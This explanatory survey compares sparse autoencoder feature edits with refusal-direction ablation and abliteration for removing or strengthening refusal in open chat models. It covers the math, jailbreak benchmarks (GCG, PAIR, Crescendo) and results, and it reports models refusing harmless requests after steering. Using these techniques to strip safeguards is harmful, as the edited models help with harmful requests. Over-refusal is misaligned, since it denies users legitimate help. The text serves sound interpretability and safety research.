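# Sparse autoencoder features compared with refusal directions for removing refusal in language models

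## How a direction edit and a feature edit work

Developers train chat models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma to refuse some requests, including requests for help with a crime. When they publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, anyone with a large enough computer can try to remove this behaviour. One way is to alter the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass along while it runs. In 2024, researchers showed that deleting a single direction from those activations largely stopped thirteen open chat models from refusing.

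A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that splits the same activations into many thousands of narrower components, called features. If only a few features carry refusal, switching them off might remove refusal while disturbing the rest of the model less than deleting the direction does. It might even remove refusal for one category of harm but not others. Several groups have tested both possibilities since late 2024, mostly on small open models.

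### Refusal training and the refusal direction

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further on examples of good replies, or with reinforcement learning, in which a second model gives lower scores to replies that break the safety guidelines. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) notes that cleverly worded prompts still get past the refusals, and that overcautious models refuse harmless requests.

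A transformer, the type of network behind all these models, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Within a layer, the attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and the MLPs process each token separately. Late layers get all their information about the prompt through the residual stream.

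Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal there with a very simple tool. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the residual stream separately over the two sets. Subtracting one average from the other gives a vector:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

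They did this at every layer and at each template token between the user's instruction and the model's reply, which produced one candidate vector per layer and position. They then used 32 further prompts of each kind to choose among the candidates, checking how well deleting each one bypassed refusal, how well adding it caused refusal, and how little it otherwise changed the model. The chosen vector, scaled to length one, is called the refusal direction because of its effect on behaviour, but that effect doesn't establish what the vector represents.

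The thirteen models came from five families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Before editing, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench test set. Deleting the direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers instead. Adding it to the activations made them refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

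### Directional ablation and abliteration

Deleting the direction means subtracting from each activation whatever part of it lies along r. For an activation h and a unit vector r, directional ablation is

h' = h − (h·r) r

The dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r, and the formula subtracts that much of r from h. Arditi and colleagues applied it at every layer and every token position so that no later layer could add the direction back.

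The same edit can be made to the weights. Each matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes W − r rᵀW, which removes the r component from everything the matrix writes. Because the stream is a sum of these contributions, removing r from all of them removes it from the stream. Arditi and colleagues therefore edited the embedding matrices, the output matrices of the attention and MLP parts, and any output biases, which produced a model that never writes r. People who publish "uncensored" models call this abliteration. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), the two versions are mathematically identical in effect but belong to different threat models, one in which an attacker interferes with the model while it runs and one in which an attacker distributes a permanently altered file.

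How well a direction edit works can depend on the system prompt, a standing instruction to the model. On 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, the edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2%, up from 7.0% before the edit. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% without its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, but with only 22.6% when that prompt was included.

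The direction edit also did little damage. Scores on three common tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within the 99% confidence interval of the original for all but two models, Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, consistently fell, by between 1.0 and 3.5 points for the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to what models already refuse. A feature edit therefore has little room to do less damage than the direction edit, at least on these tests.

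### What one vector can mix together

A difference of means includes every way the two sets of prompts differ on average. Harmful prompts lead to refusal, but they also concern different subjects and probably use different words. Arditi and colleagues note that their direction could represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name.

Later work gives some support to this worry. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study of safety across languages, summarises a finding by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that models represent harmfulness and refusal in separate directions. Harmfulness appears at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the tokens after it, and a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions (1 means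 the same direction and 0 means perpendicular) in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model.

One remedy is to compare harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered, as *ALTSTEER* (2026) does. Harmful content then appears on both sides and mostly cancels. The resulting vector may still combine several features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used an SAE to split a refusal direction into several features for tone and phrasing, and only one of them accounted for the causal effect. The model was refusing to answer factual questions there, so the result is only suggestive for safety refusals.

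Superposition is a more general reason to expect mixing. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, and a space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so some features must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks but cautioned that it was unclear how much carries over to real ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting interference, in which a reading along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping feature that is active. In its simplest case, two features share a single dimension, and every linear reading leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A readout with a cutoff at zero does much better, and recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer.

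### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

An SAE is a reader with a cutoff of this sort. It has two layers. The encoder takes an activation h and computes a strength for each feature in a large dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, feature i gets the activation

zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

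where the encoder weights wᵢ and the bias bᵢ come from training. Anything below zero becomes zero, so a feature is either off or on with some positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum, in which each active feature contributes its own decoder direction dᵢ:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training penalises both the squared distance between h and ĥ and the total strength of the active features. The second penalty makes the code sparse because it favours reconstructing each activation from few features. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should learn. After training, they work out what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most.

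Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. The reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance of the originals, so an SAE can still miss a lot. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest SAE.

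Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so most refusal studies use public ones. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released a set for every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. These SAEs use the JumpReLU activation function, which replaces the cutoff at zero with a learned threshold for each feature. Most were trained on the base models, which have not been through the chat training that largely produces refusal.

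### Editing one feature

Since the SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, there is always an error, e = h − ĥ. If an experimenter simply replaced h with an edited ĥ, the model would lose everything in e as well, and nobody could tell which of the two changes had altered its behaviour. The usual practice is therefore to edit the reconstruction and add the error back. Ablating a feature with activation z and decoder direction d takes z·d out of ĥ, and the rest cancels neatly:

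h' = (ĥ − z·d) + e = h − z·d

Prakash and colleagues ablate refusal features in this form. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an ablation that replaces the original activation with the decoded vector, including its reconstruction error.

Clamping fixes the feature at a chosen value c instead of zero:

h' = h + (c − z)·d

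Setting c = 0 gives feature ablation. A high c amplifies the feature, and *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses this to try to make a model refuse more. A negative c is also possible, although the encoder never produces negative activations. Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to clamp features outside their normal range to get interesting behaviour, but that very extreme values made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

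Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a variant between the two. They multiply a feature's activation by a constant, which is negative when they want to suppress refusal. An inactive feature stays at zero when multiplied, so this did almost nothing when they tried to cause refusals on harmless prompts, where the refusal features were at or near zero. They had to set the activations directly instead.

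### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream had only three dimensions and the model stored one feature along each. Feature 1 is active when the model is about to refuse, feature 2 is active when the text touches on a dangerous subject, and feature 3 represents something else, such as the language of the prompt. Suppose also that the harmful prompts in the training set have, on average, four more units of feature 1 and three more units of feature 2 than the harmless ones. The difference of means is then (4, 3, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.8, 0.6, 0).

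A harmful prompt might have the activation (3, 1, 2) and a harmless one (0, 1, 2). The harmless prompt might be a question about fire safety, which involves danger but doesn't call for a refusal. For the harmful prompt, h·r is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3, so directional ablation subtracts 3r, or (2.4, 1.8, 0). For the harmless prompt, h·r is 0.6, so it subtracts 0.6r, or (0.48, 0.36, 0).

| Edit | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
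|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Directional ablation along r | (0.6, −0.8, 2) | (−0.48, 0.64, 2) |
| Feature 1 ablated | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Feature 1 clamped to 5 | (5, 1, 2) | (5, 1, 2) |

Directional ablation leaves a little of the refusal feature behind and pushes the danger feature below zero, a value it would never have without the edit. It also changes the model's activations on the harmless fire-safety question, even though the refusal feature was already off there. Feature ablation removes only the refusal feature, so it leaves the activations on that question unchanged. This is why one might expect feature edits to be more precise.

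Clamping feature 1 changes the activations for both the harmful and the harmless prompt. Fixing it at 5 gives the harmless prompt more refusal than the harmful one originally had. Clamping it to a negative value would also change both.

The example favors features because its directions are perpendicular, its encoder makes no mistakes, and one feature holds all of the refusal. It may also make directional ablation look worse than it is. Directional ablation removes only as much of r as is present, so it moved the harmless prompt by 0.6 and the harmful one by 3, and a shift of 0.6 may well do the model little harm.

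### Why feature ablation does not fit into the weights

Abliteration is popular partly because it produces an ordinary model file that needs no extra software. Feature ablation cannot be converted exactly into a weight edit, because what it subtracts depends on whether the feature is active, while a weight matrix applies the same transformation to every input.

No fixed change to the matrices can reproduce a feature edit, because the edit is not linear. Suppose a feature turns on only when the encoder's reading exceeds 1.5. If an activation gives a reading of 1, the feature stays off and the edit subtracts nothing. Doubling that activation raises the reading to 2, so the feature turns on and the edit subtracts 2d. But a linear map that subtracts nothing from a vector must also subtract nothing from twice that vector. A further obstacle is that the encoder reads the whole residual stream at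 its layer, while each matrix handles only its own contribution to it.

So at least the part of the SAE that computes the edited feature has to run alongside the model. If each feature has its own threshold, that part is only one row of encoder weights and one decoder direction. Some SAEs instead keep only the k strongest features on each token, and then the whole encoder has to run, because whether one feature is kept depends on all the others.

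Deleting the decoder direction d from the weights, with W − d dᵀW, is directional ablation with d in place of r. In the three-feature example, this would give exactly the same results as feature ablation because the directions are perpendicular. When features overlap, the results can differ. Suppose we add a fourth feature with direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), and a harmless prompt activates only this feature, at strength 5, so that h = (3, 0, 4). If the encoder correctly attributes all of h to the fourth feature, feature 1 is off and feature ablation changes nothing. Deleting feature 1's direction, d = (1, 0, 0), from the weights changes the activation to (0, 0, 4), which removes part of the unrelated fourth feature.

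SAEs thus offer two possible advantages that are easy to confuse. The first is a purer direction to delete, which a weight edit can also use. The second is the ability to apply the edit only when the feature is active. A weight edit loses this ability, which depends on how accurately the encoder detects the feature.

*CRISP* (2025) approximates a feature edit in the model's weights. It picks out features that are more active on a target set of texts than on a set to be preserved, then trains the weights to keep those features inactive on the target texts. Filtering a weight change through SAE features looks less promising, judging by *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (2026), which studies fine-tuning, not refusal. The filter kept at most about 3.5% of the size of the weight change and brought no statistically significant gain on any of the seven subjects tested.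 According to the paper, SAEs decompose activations, not the weights that compute them.

### How the experiments keep score

The basic measure of success is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Arditi et al. and Prakash et al. call it the attack success rate, and Yeo et al. call it the jailbreak score. It should be reported with the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, because a model that refuses everything has a harmful-compliance rate of zero and so looks perfectly safe. The title of *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) refers to this problem. Joad et al. report both rates for every edit they try.

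Cross-entropy loss and benchmark accuracy also measure damage to the rest of the model. Cross-entropy loss measures how well the model predicts text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token that actually comes next, so lower is better. Yeo and colleagues measured a loss of 2.85 for the unedited 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the Pile, a large collection of general text. This is about as uncertain as guessing among 17 equally likely tokens. Directional ablation raised the loss to 2.94, or about 19 tokens. Benchmark accuracy is the share of correct answers on tests such as GSM8K (school mathematics) and ARC (science questions). The two measures can disagree, since a model may predict ordinary text nearly as well as before and still make mistakes in a long calculation.

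It is hard to measure whether a model has complied with a request. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They knew this method had limits and added a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Phrase matching can mislead when an edit breaks a model altogether. A reply that repeats one word for a whole page contains no stock phrase, so it is counted as a non-refusal. Treating every non-refusal as compliance would therefore count a broken model as a successful jailbreak.

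Yeo and colleagues deliberately degraded Llama 3.1's replies by pushing its features harder than in their main experiments. Some replies repeated a single word, and others gave bland advice that had little to do with the request. Phrase matching and Llama Guard both counted these replies as jailbreaks. Yeo and colleagues report in their main text that Llama Guard gives incoherent replies low risk scores, but in their appendix that it flags nonsense as unsafe, so it is not clear which way it usually errs. A HarmBench classifier, which checks whether a reply does what the harmful request asked, rejected the degraded replies. Both they and Prakash and colleagues switched to that classifier. The choice of scoring method matters a great deal when comparing a direction edit with a feature edit, because phrase matching gives a higher score to whichever edit damages the model more.

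## Splitting the refusal direction into features

Feature ablation requires a refusal feature, which an SAE might not have. Its dictionary could omit refusal or spread it over dozens of features that also have other roles. One way to check is to reconstruct the refusal direction from the SAE's decoder directions. Removing the refusal direction stops models from refusing, so a good dictionary should need only a few features to reconstruct it, and those features should be related to refusal.

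### Gradient pursuit on Phi-3 Mini

Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) explored a way to use an SAE's dictionary without its encoder, by solving for the feature strengths afresh for each vector. Finding the best possible combination would take far too long, so the team used an approximate method called gradient pursuit. To rebuild a vector v from at most k features, it works as follows:

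1. Start with no features, so that the remainder is v itself.
2. Take the dot product of every decoder direction with the remainder, and add the feature that gives the largest one.
3. Adjust the strengths of all the features chosen so far, to bring their sum closer to v.
4. Set any negative strength to zero, work out the new remainder, and return to step 2 until k rounds are done.

Step 3 matters because decoder directions overlap, so adding one feature changes the best strengths for the others. It takes little extra compute because the squared error ‖v − Σcᵢdᵢ‖² falls fastest when each strength cᵢ changes in proportion to the dot product of dᵢ with the remainder, and step 2 already computes those dot products.

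In the three-feature example, where r = (0.8, 0.6, 0), gradient pursuit would pick the refusal feature first, at strength 0.8, and then the danger feature, at strength 0.6, leaving no remainder. With k = 1, it would return only the refusal feature.

*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* (2024) applied this method to Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The researchers trained their own SAEs on instruction data, some of which Phi-3 had generated. They used a technique they called "a bit questionable" to get their refusal vector from an abliterated copy of Phi-3, whose maker had published the weights but not the vector. Abliteration removes only what a weight matrix writes along r, so subtracting the new matrix from the old one leaves a matrix that writes only along r. Singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into its main directions, should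 then return r first. But the first direction didn't work as a refusal direction. The researchers suspected it came from rounding in the stored weights, and used the second.

Gradient pursuit rebuilt this vector from two features. The texts that activated them most suggest that both relate to refusal and that one responds more to apologies. A different algorithm, FISTA, returned the same pair from the same vector. The researchers also found the pair without using the vector, by encoding harmful and harmless prompts with the SAE, averaging the feature activations over each set, and looking for the largest differences. This second check is more reassuring because it doesn't depend on the abliterated weights.

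The researchers then deleted the rebuilt vector from Phi-3's activations and measured refusals and unsafe replies on JailbreakBench. This removed refusal more effectively than deleting the original vector, and almost as effectively as deleting one optimised directly for the purpose. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed roughly the same. Among combinations of two to four features, the one that best matched the original vector was not the one that removed refusal best.

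These results are fairly weak evidence. They come from 100 samples and one safety classifier, and they got worse with either more or fewer features. The starting vector may also have been a poor one, which would make it easy to improve on. The experiment tested only whether features can supply a purer direction to delete, because the edit applied to every token, whether or not the features would have been active there.

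The same approach worked less well on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A three-feature version of Phi-3's sycophancy vector steered less effectively than the original, and for Gemma and Gemma 2 the researchers found no small combination of features that reproduced the effect.

### Why SAEs decompose steering vectors badly

The refusal direction is a steering vector, a vector that changes a model's behaviour when added to or removed from its activations. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) argued in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that the obvious way to split such a vector into features, feeding it to the SAE's encoder as though it were an activation, gives misleading answers for two reasons. They used a Gemma Scope SAE to split their main example, a vector for corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction) in the 2-billion-parameter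 Gemma 2.

The first reason is that steering vectors are very unlike the activations the SAE was trained on. The encoder's biases are suited to ordinary activations. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so it is much shorter, and the biases largely determine the encoder's output. Mayne and colleagues showed this by giving the encoder a vector of zeros. Four of the five strongest features were the same as for the corrigibility vector, and the top feature's activation was 89 for the zeros and 95 for the corrigibility vector.

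Scaling the vector to a normal length doesn't solve this. Activations share a large component regardless of the text, and the biases partly serve to cancel it. That top feature, for example, has a bias of about 86 because ordinary activations give it a strongly negative value before the bias is added. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes the shared component, and scaling the result can't restore it. With nothing to cancel, the bias makes the feature look strongly active.

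The second reason is that a difference can contain a negative amount of a feature. The refusal direction contains a negative amount of any feature that is more active on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. An SAE can't give a feature a negative strength, so it gives all such features a strength of zero. In the corrigibility experiment, 51.2% of the features that were active on either set of prompts were more active on the negative set.

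An SAE may also assign a positive strength to a feature that isn't in the vector. Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B has the direction (−0.8, 0.6), which points mostly the opposite way. A vector containing −1 of feature A is (−1, 0). Its dot product with B is 0.8, so a method that allows only positive strengths will assign B a strength of 0.8, although the vector contains none of B. Mayne and colleagues found a real pair like this, with a cosine similarity of −0.82. One feature was active mainly on the negative prompts. The SAE did not detect it and instead assigned a positive strength to its near-opposite, which was rarely active on either the positive or the negative prompts.

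Google DeepMind had already seen signs of the second problem in GPT-2 XL, with a vector meant to make the model talk about weddings. A version of the vector built only from features of the wedding prompt steered poorly. Adding a few features from the contrasting prompt made it steer much better, though the researchers couldn't explain why those features mattered.

Gradient pursuit avoids the first problem because it never uses the encoder. It still has the second, since step 4 removes negative strengths. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two sets of prompts separately and subtracting afterwards. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative, but there are two reconstruction errors instead of one. The Phi-3 researchers' second check used this method and found the same two features. The objection therefore probably doesn't invalidate their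 result, although gradient pursuit could still have missed features that mark a request as harmless.

Another approach is to train an SAE on differences between activations. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*. They paired each activation from an unsafe reply with the most similar activation from a safe one, subtracted one from the other, and trained an SAE with only 16 features on the differences. The feature strengths still couldn't be negative, but the SAE was now given the kind of input it had been trained on.

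A difference of means can contain parts with opposing effects. Some of the features Hiramatsu and colleagues found inside the "unsafe" vector made the models reject requests, for instance by calling them illegal. This helps to explain why adding the whole vector mostly failed to make the models comply. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures how much a reply helps with a harmful request, adding the vector did not raise the score in three of four combinations of model and layer. When the researchers removed a rejection component from the vector before adding it, the score at the earlier of the two layers rose from 0.06 to 0.35 in Qwen and from 0.01 to 0.08 in Llama. At the later layer, it barely changed.

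### How much depends on the SAE's training data

An SAE can also fail because its training data contained too few refusals. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, using Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. They trained two SAEs on its middle layer, one on text from the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 features and were trained with the same settings on 400 million tokens in the model's chat format.

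The two SAEs scored similarly on the usual measures. On chat data, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance in the activations and the Pile SAE explained 75%. On the Pile, the Pile SAE explained about 81% and the chat SAE about 75%.

The Pile SAE and the chat SAE differed much more in how well their features fit the refusal direction. Kissane and colleagues encoded harmful and harmless prompts separately, as Mayne and colleagues would recommend, and ranked the features by how much their average activation differed. They then fitted the refusal direction using only the top-ranked features, allowing negative coefficients. It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to fit the direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE.

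The chat SAE's top features were also easier to understand. Two were active on the template tokens after a harmful request, just before the model refuses, and one of these often involved sexual content. The third was active after harmless requests and had a negative weight, so a method that allowed only positive weights would have missed it. The Pile SAE's top two were active at the ends of the assistant's replies and on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Its closest match to the refusal direction was a feature for dangerous things in general, which tended to be active on the harmful words themselves wherever they appeared.

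Kissane and colleagues also deleted single decoder directions from the Qwen model, at every layer and token. On 100 harmful instructions, deleting the chat SAE's best feature bypassed refusal slightly better than deleting the refusal direction, while deleting the Pile SAE's best feature did worse than either. In Phi-3, by contrast, only a combination of features had been competitive with the refusal direction. The Qwen test measured only whether the model refused. The researchers read some replies to check that the model hadn't broken but ran no accuracy benchmarks, and a model this small often answers harmful requests badly anyway.

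The proposed explanation is that the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions, so an SAE with a limited dictionary gains little by using a feature to represent them. Further tests support the view that training data matters. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. Even an SAE trained only on users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, beat the Pile SAE on many of the tests.

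This complicates research that relies on public SAEs. The Qwen study began when one of its researchers noticed that a Gemma Scope SAE, trained on general text, needed many features to represent the refusal direction in Gemma 2. If an experimenter finds no clean refusal feature in such an SAE, or finds that ablating the best one works poorly, the cause may be the SAE's training data, and the model may still represent refusal fairly compactly. Kissane and colleagues had hoped one SAE would work for any task, and now think this much less likely. They suggest using much larger dictionaries or training further on relevant text. Their evidence comes from one tiny model. They used a single SAE for each combination of model and dataset, with an older design than Gemma Scope's.

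Yeo and colleagues continued training the Gemma Scope SAEs for five middle layers of Gemma 2 2B on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The cosine similarity between the original refusal direction and the rebuilt one rose from 0.86 to 0.98, so the angle between them fell from about 31 degrees to about 11 degrees.

They describe this gain as slight, and they used the original SAEs for their main experiments, where small sets of features still suppressed refusal. But the check measured the full reconstruction, which includes every active feature. A high similarity therefore shows that the SAE preserves the refusal direction, but not how many features carry it. Judging by the Qwen evidence, the choice of training text affects that number most.

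### Tone, politeness and one opening word

Even well-chosen features may capture the wording of a refusal more than its cause. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, published in November 2026, examined Qwen3-1.7B's refusals to answer factual questions about recent events. Nearly all of the refusals began with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff".

The refusal direction in this case came from a linear classifier rather than a difference of means. The classifier was trained on the activations just before the reply to distinguish 147 questions that the model refused from 402 that it answered wrongly. The difference of means had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the classifier's direction. It also captured words about the present, such as "currently", so it partly reflected the questions' subject matter.

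To split the classifier's direction into features, the study ranked all 32,768 features of a public SAE in three ways. First, it scaled the direction to a normal length and ran it through the encoder, a method to which Mayne and colleagues' first objection applies. Second, it compared the direction with each feature's decoder direction. Third, without using the direction, it compared each feature's average activation before refusals with its average activation before wrong answers.

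Splitting the refusal direction produced a set of features for tone and politeness. One marked hedging about the present moment, one marked formal language such as "hereby" and "respectfully", and another marked polite words such as "please". Others marked the first person and apology. The feature for the opening word "As" was the only one to reach the top eight in all three rankings.

All of this evidence is correlational. Features that merely accompany a refusal would appear in these rankings as readily as features that cause one. The apology feature, for example, was active before 97% of the refusals, but none of them contained the apologetic words associated with it.

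In a causal test on 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, adding enough of the opening-word feature's decoder direction at the last token of the prompt made every reply begin like a refusal, but only about 30% became full refusals. Forcing the model to start with "As", without editing its activations, produced full refusals 37% of the time. That difference means little with only 30 questions, and the feature seems to do no more than produce the first word.

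The study concludes that none of the other features produces that word, but this may be slightly too simple. Adding the apology feature's direction produced no apologies in 60 replies, but at the higher of two strengths, 13 of 30 replies opened with "There", the second most common way for Qwen to begin a refusal. The study reports no such test for the features marking hedging, formality and politeness. The SAE, which came from the base model, explained only half the variance in these activations, so it may have split or merged features that belong together. Nobody has yet checked whether this direction overlaps with the direction for refusing harmful requests.

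The opening-word feature had a cosine similarity of 0.16 to 0.25 with the classifier's direction it came from, depending on which questions the classifier had learned from, so it accounted for only about 3 to 6% of the direction's squared length. Because gradient pursuit chooses features by how much of the vector they explain, it could easily miss one like this when limited to two or three features.

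## Amplifying one refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

Another way to find refusal features is to amplify the candidates one at a time and see which make the model refuse. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft did this with Phi-3 Mini in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2024, revised 2025). To make the model safer, they clamped refusal features to high values. The model then refused many more unsafe requests, but it also refused many more harmless ones and did much worse on unrelated benchmarks. People often cite this result as evidence that editing features harms the model's performance, although the researchers never tried to remove refusal.

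### Choosing a feature from one refusal

O'Brien and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream after the sixth of Phi-3's 32 layers. The SAE has 24,576 features and keeps only the 32 strongest on each token. About 86% of its training examples were web text, and the rest were mostly chatbot conversations, jailbreak attempts and toxic statements. Judging by Kissane and colleagues' work on training data, those other examples probably helped the SAE learn refusal features.

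The researchers also trained SAEs on several other layers and picked layer six because its reconstruction loss was far lower. A lower loss doesn't mean layer six is best for controlling refusal, and they report no steering results for the other layers.

To find candidate features, the researchers gave Phi-3 a single request for instructions on making a weapon, which it refused. Fifty-two features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The researchers clamped each of these in turn to 12 and tested the model on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, many of them framed as role-play or a hypothetical scenario. A classifier from WildGuard's makers labelled each reply as a refusal or not.

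Without a clamp, Phi-3 refused 57.5% of the unsafe prompts in this sample. Clamping raised that figure for only 13 of the 52 features, four of them by less than a percentage point, so most features that are active during a refusal don't seem to cause it, at least not alone. The strongest feature raised refusal of unsafe prompts to 97%, but also raised refusal of safe prompts from 6% to 65%. The second-strongest reached 84% on unsafe prompts and only 18% on safe ones. The researchers chose the strongest for their main experiments, and later work used their selection method to suppress refusal instead.

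### Results at two clamp values

The main experiments clamped the feature at 10, which the researchers considered a reasonable balance, and at 12, for uses where safety matters most. They later tested the runner-up feature and the two features together. All figures below are percentages.

| Edit | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
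| None | 58.33 | 6.03 | 68.80 | 65.00 | 82.50 |
| Strongest feature at 10 | 90.65 | 40.63 | 58.62 | 60.11 | 69.98 |
| Strongest feature at 12 | 96.02 | 68.36 | 35.98 | 53.82 | 35.56 |
| Runner-up at 12 | 79.10 | 19.47 | 57.51 | 55.21 | 76.88 |
| Both at 12 | 98.81 | 90.26 | 25.97 | 53.18 | 8.34 |

At 12, the strongest feature made Phi-3 refuse more than two thirds of the safe prompts. An MMLU score of 35.98% is closer to the 25% expected from guessing among four options than to the original score. With both features at 12, the model's score was about what guessing would give.

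XSTest includes safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a Python process. Clamping the feature at 10 raised the refusal rate on these safe prompts from 21.6% to 36.4%, and clamping it at 12 raised the rate to 45.6%. The unedited model already refused 90.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, so clamping could add few useful refusals.

Both the safety gain and the side effects depend heavily on which feature is amplified. Amplifying the strongest feature lowered the GSM8K score by 47 points, while the runner-up lowered it by less than 6 at the same clamp value. The strongest feature also raised refusal by 38 points on unsafe WildGuard prompts and 62 points on safe ones, compared with 21 and 13 for the runner-up.

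Lower clamps can also be enough against some attacks. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a computer-optimised string of text to a harmful request to make the model start its reply by agreeing. When the strings were optimised on Phi-3 itself, clamping both features to 4 cut the attack's success rate from 53.75% to 13.00%. MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points and GSM8K accuracy didn't fall. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that GCG works by suppressing refusal features, in which case a modest clamp would restore them. They don't report how many safe prompts the model refused at this setting.

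The same approach did little against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Clamping the strongest feature to 4 lowered PAIR's average success rate only from 91% to 87%. Lowering it to 10% required a clamp of 12, which also damages the model.

### Attacks over several turns

Single prompts are a fairly easy test, so the researchers also used Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and works towards a harmful request over up to ten turns. They used GPT-4o as the attacker in 90 to 110 conversations for each of five harmful goals. Clamping the feature at 10 lowered the average success rate from 55.92% to 42.74%, and clamping it at 12 lowered the rate to 32.58%. The effect varied a lot by goal. At a clamp of 10, success at getting help with malware fell from 79.78% to 41.35%, while success at getting misleading claims about the gender pay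 gap rose slightly, from 23.66% to 27.52%.

The researchers also tested a much simpler defence, a system prompt that told Phi-3 to be responsible and to refuse people who kept trying to get around its safety instructions. It raised refusal of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 58.33% to 69.5%, about a third of the gain from the clamp at 10. But Crescendo succeeded in 71.2% of conversations with the system prompt, compared with 55.92% without it.

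It seems unlikely that a safety instruction made the model easier to attack. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 32 conversations per goal, and the paper attributes the discrepancy to the difficulty of using a language model as judge. This 15-point gap between two models with no internal edit is larger than the 13-point improvement from the clamp at 10, so the Crescendo result at that setting is weak evidence. The 23-point improvement at 12 is more convincing.

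The researchers also tried making some of Phi-3's attention heads give more weight to the system prompt, which needs no SAE. In the two versions that worked best, the model refused about 91% of unsafe WildGuard prompts, as many as with the clamp at 10. Crescendo's average success rate fell only to 66–68%. Benchmark scores again tended to fall as refusals rose, so the trade-off also occurs without SAEs.

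### Why the benchmark scores fell

On MMLU, the edited model gave wrong answers and picked option C far more often than it should have. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether it was refusing benchmark questions and found no refusals. Accuracy fell in every subject, including harmless ones such as marketing, where it dropped from 89% to 41%. In college mathematics it fell only 5 points, but the unedited model scored just 35% there, so accuracy had little room to fall.

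The SAE's imperfect reconstruction doesn't explain the lower benchmark scores either. The researchers added the reconstruction error back when they clamped features. When they ran the model on reconstructed activations without clamping, MMLU fell by about 2 points and GSM8K rose by 3.

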